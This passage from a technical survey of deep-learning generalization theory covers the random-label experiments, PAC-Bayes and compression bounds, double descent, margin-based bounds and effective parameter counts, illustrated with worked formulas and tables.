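*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) reaches the same conclusion about all bounds that ignore both the data and the training method. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, such a bound requires well over W log W examples for shallow ReLU networks. Dziugaite and Roy note that 72 hidden units are enough to make the bounds useless on MNIST. Those units have 56,448 incoming weights, slightly more than the number of images.

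They also trained larger networks on the same task.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Upper bound on VC dimension | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 26 million | 1.8% |
| Two of 300 units | 326,000 | 26 million | 1.5% |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 187 million | 1.5% |
| Three of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 121 million | 1.3% |

The network with two layers of 1,200 units has seven times as many parameters as the one with two layers of 300, but it reaches the same error with the same data. Testing is a much easier way to certify a finished network. With 10,000 test images, Dziugaite and Roy could put an upper limit on the true error only half a percentage point above the measured error, without using the VC dimension or the number of parameters. But testing can't show in advance how much data to collect.

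### The random-label experiments

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) provided the best-known evidence against both numbers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. Then they trained standard networks on it with the same settings they had used for the true labels. A random label has no connection with its image, so a network can fit such labels only by memorising them.

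The networks fitted them almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The next table gives results without regularisation (techniques, such as penalising large weights, used to prevent overfitting).

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on new images, true labels | Accuracy on training images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% |
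| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% |

After training on random labels, the small Inception network classified 9.78% of new images correctly, about the same as guessing. A larger Inception network still fitted 95.20% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes.

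The small Inception network's error on new images is 14% when it trains on the true labels and 90% when it trains on random ones. Its parameter count and VC dimension are the same in both cases, so neither explains the difference. The parameter count also explains little across architectures, since the network with the most parameters gets only 52% of new images right.

One possible reply is that training reaches only a small part of the hypothesis class, and that this part has a low VC dimension. The experiment makes that hard to believe. If training can fit most yes/no labellings of 50,000 images, the classifiers it reaches produce more than half of all 2^50,000 labellings. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, their VC dimension is then at least 25,000. (Zhang and colleagues used ten classes, but they say the same observations hold for two.)

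Regularisation doesn't explain the results either. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised Inception's accuracy on new images only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

### What later work made of random labels

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that these results could not refute VC theory, because the theory consists of theorems. When the VC dimension is large, the theory gives no useful guarantee that holds for every distribution, but a learner may still do well on the distributions it encounters.

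Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the behaviour isn't special to deep networks. A polynomial of degree 150 does the same if training penalises high-degree coefficients more than low-degree ones. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can still fit pure noise. Wilson also holds that older theory already covers such cases. One bound gives each classifier h in a countable class a weight P(h) before anyone sees the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability 1 − δ, every classifier then has an error of at most

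training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)),

where m is the number of examples. If a classifier with a description of C bits gets the weight 2^−C, the bound depends on C instead of the number of parameters. For 50,000 examples, the second term stays below 10 percentage points if C is at most about 1,440 bits, the size of 22 parameters of 64 bits each. That is a severe demand, but Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network with millions of parameters far enough to guarantee an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR10.

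Dziugaite and Roy used a related method, PAC-Bayes, which gives better guarantees when many settings near the trained weights also fit the data. They obtained a bound of 16.1% on the error of a network with 600 hidden units and small random changes to its weights. When they trained the same architecture on random labels, the bound was above 100%. The bound therefore distinguishes real labels from random ones, which the parameter count and the VC dimension cannot do.

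Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such bounds are tight only if the classifiers that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the chosen code. This is an assumption about the learning problem that VC theory doesn't need. The bounds hold for any code, but nobody can compute them before training, so we can't use them to predict whether 50,000 examples will be enough.

### Double descent

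In the classical picture, test error falls as a model gets more parameters, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a second fall after this rise, and called the whole pattern double descent. The error peaks near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly. Wilson traces the effect to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989.

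Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. If a model has W coefficients and fewer than W examples, infinitely many settings fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) restates a theorem by Hastie and colleagues about this solution, for independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance. For m examples, with m and W both large, the average squared error on new inputs is about

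B(1 − m/W) + σ²·m/(W − m),

not counting the noise in the new labels themselves. B is the sum of the squared true coefficients and σ² is the variance of the noise. The first term comes from the part of the signal that the solution misses, and the second from the noise that it fits. With 1,000 examples, B = 1 and σ² = 0.04, the formula gives these errors:

| Parameters | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Total |
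|---|---|---|---|
| 1,010 | 0.01 | 4.00 | 4.01 |
| 1,250 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.90 |

With 1,010 parameters, there is almost no choice among the perfect fits, and fitting the noise requires very large coefficients. With more parameters, many small coefficients can fit the noise together. As the number of parameters grows further, the error in this simple model rises again because the solution misses more and more of the signal.

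More data can increase the error. With 1,250 parameters, going from 1,000 to 1,200 examples raises the error from 0.36 to 1.00, because the number of examples gets closer to the number of parameters. With 5,000 examples, the error is about 0.013. *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent* (Lee and Cherkassky, 2022) reports that Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar effect in deep networks. Ng's proportionality between parameters and examples cannot describe this regime, where the error depends on the gap between the two numbers as well as their size.

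Researchers understand double descent better than they used to. In 2023, *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* estimated that they understood about 95% of it. The remaining question was why fitting noisy labels perfectly often does so little harm. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports rigorous accounts for linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but no complete theory for deep networks.

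### Margins and the size of the weights

Two replacements for the parameter count are older than these experiments. The first uses both the size of the weights and the margin, which is the distance from the model's output to the threshold between the two labels.

The fat-shattering dimension of a class of real-valued functions at scale γ is the size of the largest set of points that the class fat-shatters at that scale. The class fat-shatters a set if we can choose a level rᵢ for each point xᵢ such that, for every labelling of the points with 0s and 1s, some function in the class is at least rᵢ + γ at the points labelled 1 and at most rᵢ − γ at the points labelled 0. Without the gap of γ on each side of rᵢ, this would be the pseudo-dimension.

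For linear functions w·x, the fat-shattering dimension need not grow with the number of weights. Suppose w has length at most B, every input has length at most R, and the class fat-shatters m points with all levels at 0. Write a labelling as signs sᵢ = ±1. For each labelling some w has sᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ at every point, and adding these up gives

mγ ≤ w·(s₁x₁ + … + s_mx_m) ≤ B·|s₁x₁ + … + s_mx_m|.

If we choose the signs at random, the squared length of the sum averages |x₁|² + … + |x_m|², which is at most mR². Some choice of signs therefore makes the length at most R√m, so mγ ≤ BR√m and m is at most (BR/γ)². With B = 10, R = 1 and γ = 1, the bound is 100 points, whether the inputs have a thousand coordinates or a million. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives an equivalent bound for hyperplanes with a margin, which it credits to Vapnik.

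Margins alone are not enough to bound how much data is needed. The sine waves, for example, can come close to whichever of 1 or −1 is required at each point, so their fat-shattering dimension is infinite at every scale below 1. A bound for them also requires a limit on the frequency a.

Peter Bartlett extended the idea to sigmoid networks in 1998. Suppose a network with n inputs and one hidden layer is trained on m examples, and the absolute weights entering each unit sum to at most A. Then the error on new data exceeds an error estimate from the training data by at most about A³√(ln(n)/m), ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't depend on the number of hidden units.

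The bound is useful only if the weights are very small. For 784 inputs and 55,000 examples, the extra term is about 0.09 when A = 2 but exceeds 1 when A = 5. At the random starting weights that Dziugaite and Roy used, the sum for each hidden unit is about 23, which would make the term larger than 100.

Zhang and colleagues note that Bartlett's bound doesn't apply to ReLU networks. Newer bounds based on weight size do apply, but Dziugaite and Roy found that they gave no information about networks after ordinary training. Sterkenburg and colleagues say this is still typical when a network fits its training data perfectly. Like the parameter count, the weight size A can change while the classifier stays the same, for example when the weights before and after a ReLU are rescaled. Bounds that multiply the sizes of successive layers avoid this problem.

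A measure that is useless as a guarantee can still rank networks correctly. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* tested this for about 40 measures, including a VC bound and the parameter count. According to Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, it found that many measures based on weight size were less reliable than PAC-Bayes measures and some measures of how fast the training loss rises when the weights change. Later work showed that such comparisons between measures depend on the experimental conditions, and Nakai and colleagues found the same when they tested networks on corrupted images.

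### The effective number of parameters

The second replacement counts how many parameters a fitted model effectively uses. Statisticians developed it for smoothers, models whose prediction at x is a weighted sum of the training labels,

s₁(x)y₁ + … + s_m(x)y_m.

In a linear smoother, the weights sᵢ(x) depend on the inputs but not on the labels. Examples include ordinary linear regression and the nearest-neighbour method that averages the labels of the k closest training points.

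If a prediction at x is a sum of the m labels weighted by s₁(x), …, s_m(x), and each label contains independent noise of variance σ², the prediction has variance σ²(s₁(x)² + … + s_m(x)²). The effective number of parameters is m times the average of s₁(x)² + … + s_m(x)² over a chosen set of inputs. For ordinary regression with fewer coefficients than examples, averaging over the training inputs gives exactly the number of coefficients. Averaging k neighbours gives each a weight of 1/k, so the sum of squares is 1/k and the effective number is m/k, or 500 with 10,000 examples and k = 20.

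Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue for measuring the effective number of parameters at new inputs. A regression that fits its training data perfectly returns each training point's own label, so its effective number is always m at the training inputs, but it can vary at new ones. In the regression example with 1,000 examples, the effective number at new inputs is about m²/(W − m), which is 100,000 for 1,010 parameters, 4,000 for 1,250 and 111 for 10,000. Multiplying it by σ²/m gives the fitted-noise column of the table. But the effective number doesn't account for the missed signal, which is why the model with 111 effective parameters still has a large error.

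Curth and colleagues used this measure to re-examine Belkin's evidence from decision trees, boosting and linear regression. In the tree experiment, Belkin first increased the parameter count by adding leaves to a single tree. When the tree couldn't usefully grow further, Belkin added more trees and averaged their predictions. The second descent starts exactly at this switch, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier. The boosting experiment similarly switches from adding boosting rounds to averaging several models.

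In linear regression the switch is harder to see. Once there are more features than examples, the smallest-coefficient solution is equivalent to fitting m combinations of the features. Extra features improve these combinations but don't increase their number. Curth and colleagues also created several peaks by alternating between fitting more combinations and adding more features.

In all three cases, the effective number of parameters at new inputs stopped increasing at the switch. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this number, the second descent disappeared and the points lay on ordinary U-shaped curves. The parameter count had therefore been the wrong quantity to plot error against. They did not analyze deep networks, and whether the result holds there is an open question.

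Wilson prefers a related count, based on how many directions in parameter space the data determine sharply, and reports that it tracks the second descent in both a deep network and a linear model. In 2023 Curth and colleagues had objected to an earlier use of this count, because in linear regression it doesn't fall once the parameters outnumber the examples. Both counts require a fitted model, so they can help compare models but can't help plan how much data to collect.

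### The case for VC dimension

A guarantee for every distribution has to cover tasks like the one with coin-toss labels, but real tasks are rarely that hard. Average-case analysis replaces the worst distribution with a typical one. In 1994 Manfred Opper used methods from statistical physics to study the parity machine, a network whose output depends on whether the number of active hidden units is odd or even. Adding hidden units while keeping the total number of weights the same raises its VC dimension.

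Opper found that both numbers matter, at different stages. The network does no better than guessing until it has seen a critical number of examples, which grows with the VC dimension. With many more examples than that, the error falls at a rate that depends on the number of weights, not the number of hidden units. VC bounds greatly overestimate the error at this stage. For this network, at least, the parameter count is the better guide once there is plenty of data.

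In the same year, Vladimir Vapnik, Esther Levin and Yann LeCun proposed measuring an effective VC dimension by experiment. The experimenter draws two sets of examples and looks for a classifier whose error rates on them differ as much as possible, by flipping the labels in one set and training on both together. The difference can be close to 1 when the sets are small, and it shrinks as they grow. Fitting a theoretical curve to these measurements gives an estimate of the effective VC dimension. They demonstrated the method on linear classifiers.

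The result depends on the input distribution and the training method, so it could be much lower than the VC dimension of the whole class. This seems unlikely to help for modern networks. A network that can memorise random labels for all 50,000 CIFAR10 images would keep the difference at 1 for two sets of 25,000, so we could conclude only that d is too large to measure with that much data.

Lee and Cherkassky make the strongest claim for the theory, that VC bounds fully explain double descent. They agree that the parameter count is a poor measure, but they blame the people who equate it with VC dimension. In their account, adding parameters raises the VC dimension until the model fits the training data. Beyond that point training favours small weights, so the VC dimension falls. For a linear classifier on N features with inputs of length at most 1, they use the estimate

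h ≤ min(|w|², N) + 1,

where h is the VC dimension and w is the trained weight vector. When the training error is zero, their bound on the test error is (3h/n)(ln(n/h) + 1), where n is the number of examples. They tested this on 800 images of the digits 5 and 8, with random ReLU features and a trained linear output. As N grew, the bound rose and fell in much the same way as the measured error.

This is good evidence that weight size tracks the error in such models, but weaker evidence for VC theory. By the usual definition, the VC dimension of linear classifiers on N features is N + 1 whatever weights training finds. |w|² is the fat-shattering bound for functions with a margin, so the explanation depends on margins. Their estimate also needs inputs of length at most 1. They rescaled the feature values to between −1 and 1 to meet this condition, but a vector of 800 such values can still have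 length 28.

Lee and Cherkassky recommend the constants 3 and 1 in the bound for real data. The proven worst-case bound uses 4 and 2, so their curves are a model of the error and not a guarantee. They say that bounds of this type give an excess error of about 10% when h/n is 0.1, but with their own constants and logarithm, the bound is 99%.

Noisy labels also limit how small a bound on the gap between training and test error can be. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if even the best possible classifier gets a fraction q of new labels wrong, a model with zero training error has a gap of at least q. A valid bound on that gap can't fall below q, however many examples there are. In Lee and Cherkassky's experiments with noisy labels, the models past the peak did worse than the best model before it.
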